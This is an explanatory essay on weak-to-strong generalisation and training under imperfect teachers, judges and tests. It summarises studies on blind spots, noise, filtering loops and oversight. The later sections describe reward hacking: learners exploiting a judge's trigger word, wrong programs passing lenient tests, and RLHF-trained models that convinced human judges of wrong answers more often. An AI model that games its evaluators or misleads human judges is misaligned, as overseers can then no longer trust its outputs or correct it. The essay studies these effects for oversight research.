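Suppose a teacher sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 70% of them right. The learner isn't told what the two piles mean, but it can already detect many properties of a review, such as its length, its genre and, with 95% accuracy, whether the writer liked the film. Its judgments of whether the writer liked the film will match about 68 of the teacher's first 100 labels, while an unrelated property such as length will match about 50. That difference is usually enough for the learner to identify the task. It can then sort reviews with 95% accuracy, although the teacher's labels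 could not have taught it to read that well.

By the same reasoning, this can fail if the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern. The learner may then also be able to detect "what this teacher would say", which matches all 100 labels.

### A small model teaches a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human teacher. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger pretrained model, the learner, on the small model's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and treated its accuracy as the highest the learner could be expected to reach. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* occurs when the learner becomes more accurate than its weaker teacher.

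They measured success by the share of the gap that the learner recovered:

share recovered = (learner − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the learner 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the learner has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the teacher and the copy, or 50%. A learner that recovered 10% would be right 63% of the time. The measure does not reflect the size of the gap, so with the same teacher, a learner at 61% and a copy at 62% would also give a score of 50%.

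The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. The learners beat their teachers in almost every combination, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Share recovered by plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, all yes/no | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest learners | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest learner |
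| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and learner were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training on the replies without the preferences: a further 10 to 20 points |

The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that strengthens the learner's own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. It helped most when the learner was far stronger than the teacher and slightly hurt performance when the learner was small. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends this idea by using the learner's own labels on questions it can already answer.

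The results were weakest on the task closest to learning from human verdicts. The large model learned little about people's preferences from a small model's imitation of them. The "correct" labels in this task were also people's preferences, so even a share of 100% would not have shown that the large model judged replies better than people do.

Two further experiments support the idea that the labels mostly identified a task the learner could already do. On many of the language tasks, showing the largest models five correctly labelled examples, without any training, worked about as well as training them on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also used correct labels to fit a weighted sum of the large model's internal activity that predicted the right answers. Its accuracy averaged 72%. When they first trained the model on the weak teacher's flawed labels and then repeated the procedure,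 accuracy rose to 78%, so the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

### The misfit inequality

A learner that agreed with its teacher on everything would have exactly the teacher's accuracy, so any gain has to come from disagreement. The *misfit inequality* makes this precise. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trace it to work by Charikar and colleagues in 2024 and write it in this general form:

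learner's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + residual

The misfit is the average disagreement between learner and teacher. Error and misfit are measured here by squared differences, or by related measures that suit predicted probabilities, not by the share of wrong answers.

Suppose the true temperature on four afternoons was 20°C and the teacher's labels are 18, 24, 19 and 23. The teacher's average squared error is (4 + 16 + 1 + 9)/4 = 7.5. The learner can give only one figure for all four afternoons, so it gives the mean label, 21. Its average squared disagreement with the labels is (9 + 9 + 4 + 4)/4 = 6.5. Its squared error against the true temperature is 1, which equals 7.5 − 6.5, so the residual is zero and the learner's error is lower than the teacher's by the full amount of the disagreement.

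If the learner says 25 instead, its misfit rises to 22.5 and its error to 25, so the residual must be 40. In this example, the residual is twice the learner's distance from the truth (5) times its distance from the mean label (4). Xu and colleagues derive a residual with the same structure, except that the second factor is the learner's distance from the average of all the teachers that could have produced it. Disagreement therefore helps when the learner departs from an individual teacher's quirks but stays close to what such teachers would say on average. A learner that answers at random disagrees with its teacher a lot but gains nothing, because its residual is large.

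Xu and colleagues also show that, for one kind of linear regression, enlarging the learner shrinks the residual to zero but leaves some misfit, which guarantees a gain. In their analysis of classifiers, learners that make confident predictions do better, which fits the success of the confidence method on language tasks.

When a teacher and learner disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, so the idea is easy to express as accuracy. Suppose the teacher is right on 60 of 100 questions and the learner disagrees on 20. The learner scores 60 + 18 − 2 = 76 if it is right on 18 of those 20, and 60 if it is right on 10. The number of disagreements is the same in both cases, and the inequality can't distinguish them without ground truth either, because its residual depends on how far the learner is from the truth.

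### Why learners don't copy every mistake

Training pushes the learner to match its teacher's labels, so to outperform the teacher it must somehow avoid matching the wrong ones. One explanation is that the learner can represent things the teacher can't. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a simple teacher network that can use only easy features and a richer learner that can also use hard ones. They compare this to recognising a dog by its face or its tail.

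Suppose that of 100 pictures, 80 show the animal's face and tail, 10 only the face and 10 only the tail. A teacher that recognises only faces gets 90 right and guesses the other 10, for about 95 in all. The 80 pictures that show both features are labelled correctly, so the learner can learn the tail from them. It can then recognise the tail-only pictures too, even though the teacher guessed their labels. This requires plenty of pictures with both features. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learner's error on new examples can fall close to zero while it still disagrees with many of its training labels. When they kept training until it matched every label, its error rose back to about the teacher's.

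That last result suggests that a learner may also outperform its teacher because training stops, or some other constraint takes effect, before it has absorbed the teacher's mistakes. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how much this can help in a simple kind of network where only the last layer learns. When error is measured as a fraction of the size of the quantity being predicted, the learner's error can't fall below the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a learner with an error of 0.01. For some targets, stopping at the right moment gives an improvement of roughly this size, while training indefinitely reproduces the teacher exactly. The result assumes that their simplified formulas describe the actual networks, which they support with simulations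 but don't prove.

Both explanations give the learner an advantage, either in what it can represent or in how it trains. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, September 2026) shows that neither advantage is necessary. Its teacher and learner are linear regressions with the same inputs, number of parameters and training rule, and both train to completion. The learner can still outperform the teacher if it receives the right number of teacher labels. With fewer labels than parameters, it doesn't have enough information to reproduce the teacher, and what it misses may contain more of the teacher's noise than of the truth. With too few labels it misses too much of the truth, and with too many it also learns the noise. Depending on the noise and on how the inputs vary, the learner outperforms the teacher within one range of label counts, within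 two separate ranges, or at any count below the number of parameters.

These explanations are compatible, and the experiments with language models show signs of more than one. Burns and colleagues found that larger learners copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to memorise them, which suggests that better representations matter. But when the learner was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but the researchers could identify the peak only by checking against ground truth. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models in which adding more teacher labels eventually removed the learner's advantage.

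A small model makes much the same mistake on similar questions, so extra labels teach the mistake more thoroughly. If its errors were random, more labels would always help. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that, in its framework, the learner's prior knowledge and the teacher's labels are both biased, and combining them generally doesn't lead to the truth, however much data there is.

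The theories also differ on where the improvement comes from. Zeinalpour and Najafi's learner starts with no knowledge, so a learner that beats a weak teacher hasn't necessarily drawn on its pretraining. Telling whether the improvement came from pretraining requires controls, which "How to test whether a learner has passed its teacher" describes.

### Deciding which labels and teachers to trust

If copied mistakes are the problem, removing the worst labels should help. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak teacher's answer was correct, using the teacher's internal activity as it finished answering. They trained the network on questions with known answers, then used it to score the teacher's answers to other questions. The learner trained only on the highest-scoring answers. The table compares this learner with one trained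 on the same number of randomly chosen teacher labels and another trained on the same number of correct labels.

| Task | Teacher and learner | Teacher | Learner before training | Random labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2, 1B and 7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7B and 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
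| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Trusted labels worked better than random ones in every row, and on general knowledge they worked as well as correct labels. But the 7B learner was already 22 points ahead of its teacher before training, which is 72% of the gap by Burns and colleagues' measure. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid counting what the learner already knew by measuring recovery from its own starting point, which gives 48% for random labels and 99% for trusted ones.

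They also trained models on the models' own answers. The 1B model's general knowledge score rose from 43.1% to 49.0% after training on a random selection of its own labels, and to 49.6% after training on correct ones. A model can't learn new facts from its own answers, so even with correct labels, it probably learned mostly how to do the task.

In the Qwen3 chess row, training on trusted labels worked better than training on correct ones because the two sets of labels came from different puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the learner scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. The method had selected puzzles that were better to learn from. They were easier on average, but random puzzles of the same difficulty gave only 35.9%, so difficulty doesn't explain the gain. Repeating the procedure through a series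 of larger models, each teaching the next, raised the 14B learner to 48.2%.

The method worked less well when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also can't transfer directly to human teachers, because it reads the teacher's internal activity. A version for people would need some other sign of reliability, such as how long they take or how sure they say they are.

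A developer with several teachers also has to choose among them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the learner set each teacher's weight during training. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, although it had no information about the teachers' accuracy.

However, the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one to learn from. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) give an example in which the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the learner's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would arise if the teacher's error had two parts, of sizes 4 and 1, and the learner had an error of 2 even with perfect labels. A learner that could copy only the smaller part would have an error of 3, while one that could copy only the larger part would have an error of 6, more than its teacher's.

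In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the learner was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. They also prove that, in general, no amount of unlabelled data can settle the choice of teacher. In one of their examples, the same unlabelled data are consistent with a certain teacher raising the learner's squared error by 1 or lowering it by 3. A modest number of correct labels can be enough to determine which is true. The proofs cover linear learners and all the data are synthetic, so it is unknown how often accuracy is a poor guide to a teacher's value in practice.

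### Would a person make a good weak teacher?

Burns and colleagues give two reasons to expect worse results with human teachers. First, a language model has read an enormous amount of human writing, including mistakes, so "what a person would say" may be one of the easiest patterns for it to pick up. It has had no comparable practice at predicting what a small language model would say. Second, people have already written down the answers to many of these test questions, or to similar ones, and knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to bring out.

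They offer some evidence against the second worry. An old image classifier, AlexNet, taught a newer vision model that had learned from pictures without category labels, and the newer model still ended up well ahead of AlexNet. They have no direct evidence on the first worry. They suggest using young schoolchildren as teachers to check, but all their own teachers were models.

There is also a reason to expect better results with human teachers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains weak-to-strong gains by what the teacher and learner each know that the other doesn't, and Li and Cai cite it as evidence that gains depend on this as well as on the teacher's accuracy. Someone who has spent years repairing engines probably differs more from a large language model than a small language model does. Whether that difference outweighs the large model's ability to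 imitate people has to be tested, and the answer probably varies with the subject. Encouragingly, the crowd workers' verdicts on bird photographs improved a classifier that had started with expert labels, but that classifier had not trained on people's opinions about birds.

### From labels to verdicts

Most of these learners received labels that their teachers chose before training began, rather than verdicts on the learners' answers. This makes little difference on yes/no questions, provided that seeing the learner's answer doesn't sway the teacher.

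On open-ended questions, a teacher's verdicts can be better training material than the teacher's own answers. Suppose a teacher who answers 60% of questions correctly approves only answers that match their own, and the learner is right half the time. If their mistakes are unrelated and two wrong answers match 10% of the time, the teacher approves 32 of every 100 answers, and 30 of those are right. About 94% of the approved answers are correct, compared with 60% of the teacher's own. However, the teacher also rejects 20 right answers.

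The effect of those rejections depends on the learner's other answers. Under GRPO, a learner that gives the right answer eight times out of eight keeps it even if the teacher rejects all eight, because identical verdicts have no effect. Training on the teacher's label would have pulled the learner towards the teacher's mistake. But if one of the eight is the teacher's own wrong answer, and the teacher approves it, that answer gets a weight of about +2.6 and the seven right ones get about −0.4 each. Prior knowledge therefore protects a learner only if the learner almost never makes the mistake its teacher would approve.

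The mathematics experiment in the table comes closest to training on verdicts. The learner wrote its own solutions and GRPO rewarded them, presumably for matching the weak teacher's answer. The learner's score rose from 18.9% to 26.0% with a random sample of labels from a teacher that scored 4.3% on the test, but it rose to 26.8% when the learner's own answers replaced the teacher's. Since some Qwen models also improve with random rewards, these results are better evidence that training can bring out existing ability than that the learner learned much from the teacher's verdicts.

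The inference from labels to verdicts is therefore sound when the learner already produces right answers fairly often, seldom shares its teacher's mistakes, and can apply what it learns from well-judged questions to the rest. It is weakest when training continues for a long time, because a learner that keeps trying new answers can find some that the teacher would wrongly approve, while a fixed set of labels contains only the mistakes the teacher has already made. Burns and colleagues measured how well their large models predicted people's preferences, but didn't test what would happen if another model were then trained to score highly on those predictions.

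## Errors the teacher makes consistently

A teacher whose J is well above zero on average can still train a learner to be wrong about a whole subject. Suppose the example teacher has a blind spot covering 10% of the questions. On those questions, the teacher approves only 20% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones, so J is −0.7. On the other 90% of questions, the teacher approves the usual 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7. If the learner is equally accurate on both sets of questions, the overall J is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.56.

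The table shows a learner that starts out answering every question correctly half the time and retrains on its approved outputs. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.5 outside the blind spot and divides them by 4.5 inside it.

| Round | Right outside the blind spot | Right inside it | Right overall | Outputs approved | J on the learner's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
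| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 55% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 82% | 18% | 75% | 77% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 95% | 5% | 86% | 87% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 99% | 1% | 89% | 89% | 0.06 |

The learner's accuracy approaches 90%, compared with 60% for the teacher answering unaided. But the learner ends up wrong on every question in the blind spot, including questions it used to get right half the time. The approval rate doesn't reveal these errors, because it also rises towards 90%, above the 83% that a learner that was never wrong would get.

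J falls during training, even though the teacher doesn't change, because a growing share of the learner's remaining mistakes are in the blind spot, where the teacher approves them. By the end, the teacher approves 90% of the learner's right outputs and 90% of its wrong ones. A J measured before training applies to a mixture of outputs that the learner no longer produces.

Asking for more verdicts on each output makes the blind spot worse. If the verdicts vary independently, a majority vote of three would approve 97% of wrong outputs in the blind spot and only 10% of right ones, even though the overall J at the start would rise from 0.56 to 0.69.

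### When the learner generalises

The table treats each question separately, but learners usually apply what they learn to other questions too. The teacher would approve a rule's answers 83% of the time if the rule were right everywhere, 90% if it were right everywhere except in the blind spot, and 27% if it were wrong everywhere. A learner that can't distinguish blind-spot questions from the rest has to choose between being right everywhere and being wrong everywhere, and being right wins more approval. It then answers the blind-spot questions correctly, although the teacher would reject most of those answers. A learner that can tell the questions apart gets more approval by being wrong in the blind spot, so greater ability can make a learner more likely to copy the teacher's consistent mistakes.

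Generalising can also spread a mistake. A teacher who believes Sydney is the capital of Australia might lead a learner to conclude that a country's capital is always its largest city. Verdicts on other countries would correct this, but without them the learner might answer "Toronto" for Canada and "Istanbul" for Turkey, even if the teacher knows both capitals.

Some consistent errors depend on the output rather than the question. Gupta and Joshi give an answer's format and a keyword as examples, and point out that a learner can learn to trigger such an error but not a random one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested how much consistency matters by giving machine judges deliberate faults. When a judge always approved wrong answers that contained a certain trigger ("python"), training collapsed. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed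 completely. At 50%, the learner stopped exploiting the fault and learned almost as well as it would have with accurate verdicts. This makes sense if the judge approved all right answers, because a wrong answer would then get as much reward as a right one when the trigger always works, but only half as much on average when it works half the time.

### A limit that more data can't remove

Angluin and Laird showed that enough data can overcome random mistakes in up to half of the labels. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied the opposite extreme, where each example has a probability β of coming from an adversary who may supply any question with any label. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learner's current state, and has unlimited computing power.

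Suppose β is 10% and two candidate rules disagree on 11.1% of questions. Of 1,000 examples, about 900 are genuine, and about 100 of those fall where the rules disagree. The adversary uses the other 100 examples to repeat those questions with the opposite labels. The data now support both rules equally, whichever one is correct, so the learner can't tell which is correct. If it picks the wrong rule, it is wrong on 11.1% of questions. More data doesn't help, because the contradictory examples increase in proportion.

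In general, the adversary can hide which rule is correct when the two disagree on a share D of questions and β = (1 − β)·D. The error that may remain is therefore

D = β/(1 − β)

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that, in several models with an adversary, the share of corrupted examples is essentially a lower bound on the learner's error. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states the same limit in reverse, as the amount of corruption that makes a given accuracy impossible however many examples the learner sees.

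The example teacher with the blind spot falls between these extremes. It gives the wrong verdict on 22% of outputs when judging a learner that is right half the time. On yes/no questions, the learner could become almost perfect if all those mistakes were random. If an adversary had placed them, up to 28% of the learner's answers might remain wrong. The learner ends up wrong on 10%, because only the mistakes outside the blind spot average out. Real teachers don't usually try to mislead the learner or choose the questions that would confuse it most, so the adversarial limit is too pessimistic for most of them. But it shows that predicting how accurate the learner will become requires knowing the pattern of the teacher's errors as well as their rate.

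### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse the approve-and-retrain loop for a learner that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The correct weights are θ*. The judge has its own best guess at the weights, θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". When the learner generates a value y for inputs x, the judge answers "yes" if

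|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

The left side is the distance between the learner's value and the value the judge would predict. On the right, σ_c allows for ordinary noise in the data, and r reflects how unsure the judge is about the weights. The correct weights lie within a distance r of the judge's guess. The learner first fits its weights to some real data, then repeatedly generates new data and refits its weights to the values the judge accepts.

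The learner's first weights are partly wrong by chance (variance) because it had limited real data. In a single round, filtering reduces this variance by removing the generated values furthest from the judge's expectations. It also pulls the weights towards θ_c, which adds bias if θ_c differs from θ*. The round improves the learner when the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias.

Over many rounds, the influence of the original data fades and the judge's pull accumulates. Yi and colleagues prove that the learner's weights converge to θ_c if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter judge gets the learner there faster but doesn't change the destination. There are three possible outcomes:

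- If the judge's best guess is correct, the learner converges to the truth.
- If the judge is slightly biased, the learner may improve at first, then level off or get worse.
- If the judge is strongly biased, the learner ends up worse than it started.

Suppose the learner is estimating a single number, the truth is 20, and the judge's best guess is 21. Ignoring chance, a learner that starts at 25 improves until it reaches 21. One that starts at 20.5 gets worse. One that starts at 17 passes through 20 on its way to 21, so it is briefly more accurate than the judge, but only someone with the ground truth would know when to stop training.

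The argument for a ceiling succeeds in this case in the long run. The judge approves values close to its own answer, so its verdicts favour that answer. The model leaves out answers like the queen sacrifice, which the club player could recognise but not find.

Yi and colleagues ran a 60-round simulation in which the learner did settle on a biased judge's weights. They also tested the loop on two more realistic tasks without human judges. In one, a network learned to draw handwritten digits, starting from 500 real images. A second network scored how real each drawing looked, and the learner retrained on the top 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds, the learner scored 21.2 on a measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a network trained on 60,000 real images. With weaker judges, the learner leveled off sooner or got worse, and without filtering, the images deteriorated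 badly. The best judge had been trained on all 60,000 real images, so the learner was probably picking up information the judge already had rather than going beyond it.

In the other task, a small language model wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories and retrained on the 12.5% that shared the most words with reference summaries. Its scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while scores barely changed when it retrained without filtering. This supports the prediction of early gains but is weak evidence for convergence to a judge's mistaken beliefs. The judge had the reference summaries, so the small model may have reached the limit of its own ability.

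Random mistakes can also become permanent if the loop stores what the judge accepts. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a learner that keeps every accepted output and trains on the whole collection. One mistaken approval then affects every later round, much as a consistent error would. The problem grows as new discoveries become rarer. Suppose half of the learner's outputs are wrong, and the judge approves 1% of those and 90% of the right ones. If 10% of all outputs are both new and right, the judge accepts 18 new discoveries for every mistake. If only 0.1% are, it accepts more than five mistakes for every new discovery.

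### Mistakes that never reach the training data

Approving a wrong answer can do harm even if the learner never trains on that answer. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a system in which a cheap model answers questions and a judge decides whether to accept each answer. If the judge rejects an answer, a stronger model replaces it, and the cheap model trains on the replacement. Wrong answers that the judge accepts go straight to users and are never corrected.

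Rajput and colleagues argue that these accepted mistakes set a lower limit on the error rate that users see. If the learner is wrong 40% of the time and the judge accepts a quarter of its wrong answers, users receive wrong answers 10% of the time. Training on corrections removes the mistakes the judge can detect. It does not directly train the learner to avoid the rest, but it can still reduce them if what the learner gains from corrections carries over to them.

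A simulation tested this with 10 possible answers. The judge approved every answer in a fixed region covering 70% of the inputs and was fairly accurate elsewhere. Rejected answers were replaced with correct ones. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

| What the learner trained on | Learner's own error | Error that users saw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 43.8% | 33.4% |
| Corrections | 30.4% | 24.9% |
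| Corrections and accepted answers | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Corrections from a perfect judge | 28.3% | 0% |

The blind region did set a floor on the learner's error, but it was lower than the 33.4% that would have remained if corrections outside the region had not improved answers inside it. They did because the learner was a simple classifier that applied the same weights everywhere. The blind region raised the learner's error by only about 2 percentage points compared with training under a perfect judge. Adding accepted answers to the training data made the learner worse, because some of those answers were wrong. The learner also received the right answer with every rejection, which verdicts alone would not provide.

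The experiments with real language models can't confirm the floor, because training made the learners worse. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered school mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini judged the answers without seeing the solutions. The share of wrong answers reaching users ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds, while the judge's estimate stayed at about 3%. The low estimate isn't surprising, because much of the output was answers the judge had already accepted. Other runs collapsed completely when training on the hardest problems, with corrections in an unfamiliar style, broke the learner's answer format. The training method therefore seems more likely than the judge's blind spot to have caused the decline. Each result comes from a single run.

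Measurements that involved no training are more informative about the blind spots. GPT-4o mini, acting as the judge, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, but 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were harder to detect. A blind spot measured on one learner may therefore be much larger for another. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, while two stronger judges accepted 5% to 9%.

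### Tests that always pass the same wrong program

The lenient tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* are an example of consistent error that nobody introduced for the experiment. The study trained three small language models on 250 programming tasks with about three tests each. For comparison, it trained other copies of the models on the same tasks with about 100 stricter tests each. The study was preregistered, and each version of the training ran five times for 400 steps.

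About 15% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, and this share hardly changed during training. The share was also flat for the Llama model and fell slightly for the DeepSeek model. In fresh 800-step runs with the Llama and DeepSeek models, it showed no clear trend, although there were too few Llama runs to rule out a modest rise.

Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that wrong answers die out when J is above zero, as it was on average for these tests. The slight fall for the DeepSeek model fits this prediction, but the flat results don't. The flat results may occur because J can be zero for a particular wrong program even when it is positive overall. If the tests always pass both that program and a right one, both get the same reward, so the verdicts don't favour the right one. In the approve-and-retrain calculation, the ratio between two such programs never changes.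 Under GRPO, whichever was more common at the start should eventually replace the other, but the longer runs showed no sign of this.

The learner also rarely wrote a correct program during training on tasks where every passing program sampled before training was wrong. Among the groups of eight attempts that contained both passes and failures, only 15% included a correct program. The untrained models already made most of the recurring mistakes that the tests let through, so training seems to have preserved existing errors rather than taught new ones.

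The lenient tests did little measurable harm on new tasks. After 400 steps, the Qwen models trained with them solved 0.2 percentage points fewer problems than those trained with stricter tests, and the study ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence. But a lenient test usually passes right programs as well as wrong ones, whereas a person with a false belief may accept a wrong answer and reject the right one, which makes J negative. The study therefore doesn't show that a human teacher's blind spots would be equally harmless.

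### A network that learned dermatologists' mistakes

Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly, with human judgements, in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*. They trained the same kind of network on two sets of labels for 804 images of melanomas and harmless moles. One set came from biopsies, which served as ground truth. The other came from the majority opinion of dermatologists, with an average of 21 judging each image.

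On 384 test images, the dermatologists' majority opinion agreed with the biopsy 65.1% of the time. The network trained on their opinions agreed with it 64.2% of the time, and the network trained on biopsies 73.8%. The dermatologists' accuracy was low partly because all the images showed cases that doctors had thought worth a biopsy, which tend to be difficult. The network trained on their opinions did not outperform them, even though averaging 21 opinions should already have removed many random mistakes.

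A small number of images could also explain why the network didn't do better. If 35% of the labels were wrong at random, it would need about 11 times as many examples as with perfect labels. But the network matched the dermatologists' opinion on 75% of the test images, which suggests that it had learned their mistakes. If those mistakes had been unrelated to anything in the images, a network that was right 64.2% of the time would have matched the dermatologists on about 54%.

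Hekler and colleagues tested only one network design, but similar patterns may be common in medicine. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, labelling errors in cancer data are more often concentrated in some conditions than spread evenly across all of them. The dermatologists gave labels rather than verdicts on the network's answers, but this probably makes little difference because there were only two possible diagnoses.

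## Training for approval, and ways to help the judge

When a teacher has a blind spot, the false positive rate rises during training because more and more of the learner's remaining mistakes are ones the teacher approves. The same can happen without a blind spot if some mistakes are harder to notice than others.

### How the false positive rate rises

Suppose two-thirds of the learner's wrong outputs contain an obvious mistake, which the example teacher always catches. The other third contain a subtle mistake, which the teacher misses 60% of the time, so the teacher approves 20% of wrong outputs overall. The learner then retrains on the approved outputs, none of which contains an obvious mistake, so every wrong output in the next round contains a subtle one. The teacher approves 60% of these. The true positive rate is still 90%, so J has fallen from 0.7 to 0.3.

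The learner keeps improving because J is above zero, but more slowly. If it starts at 50% accuracy, it reaches 82% after one round, as it would with fixed rates. The second round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 instead of 4.5, so accuracy rises to 87% rather than 95%. Reaching 95% takes five rounds instead of two.

The teacher's error rates measured at the start are now misleading. After the first round, about 18 of every 100 outputs are wrong. At the original false positive rate, the teacher would approve fewer than 4 of those 18, but the teacher approves about 11. The teacher approves 85% of all outputs. Someone who used the original error rates to estimate the learner's accuracy from that figure would get 92%, which is 10 points too high.

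If the teacher missed more than 90% of subtle mistakes, J would become negative after the first round, and further training would make the learner worse.

### People judging a model before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People judged a language model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the researchers compared these verdicts with ground truth.

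In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was correct. The 35 judges were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide.

In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether it worked. The 10 judges were students with Python experience. They had 10 minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, judges earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

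The model was not trained on these judges' verdicts. For reading, the training used a *reward model*, which learns to predict people's verdicts and then scores the learner's outputs in place of human judges. One version had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and another from their general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

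| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three settings. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed does not explain their rise. The judges also tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of judges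 made more mistakes when evaluating the model after its training.

The error rates also give a rough estimate of J. The model answered about half the reading questions correctly, and at 50% accuracy J equals one minus twice the judges' error rate. Training on general chatbot preferences therefore lowered J from about 0.18 to 0.04, and training with the more specialised reward model lowered it from about 0.14 to −0.17. In the second case, training the model further on the judges' own verdicts would have pushed it towards wrong answers.

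Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding right answers on the reading task and programs that passed every test on the programming task. Judges then evaluated outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions in each task. This time correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, judges often said they were unsure, probably because the reward did not improve the model's explanations. In the programming task, their confidence better predicted whether a program worked.

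The comparison suggests that most of the rise in false positives came from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general. It also shows that a learner can become more accurate without earning much more approval.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the reading experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model did not see the passages. The learner therefore had little chance of working out the right answer, and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the learner chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

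They then gave the learner and the reward model the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the learner reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they again cut the learner's passages short and gave the reward model none, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, though, whereas it had done so in their rerun of the original set-up.

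This undermines the claim that ordinary training raises approval without improving accuracy. But Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judging. A learner that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing on the other 28%. Chandna and colleagues also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but did not fix the fault and rerun that experiment.

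Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic, because human judges often lack it too. The experiment is therefore better evidence about teachers who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones than about human feedback in general. A teacher without access to the facts can reward only how convincing an answer sounds.

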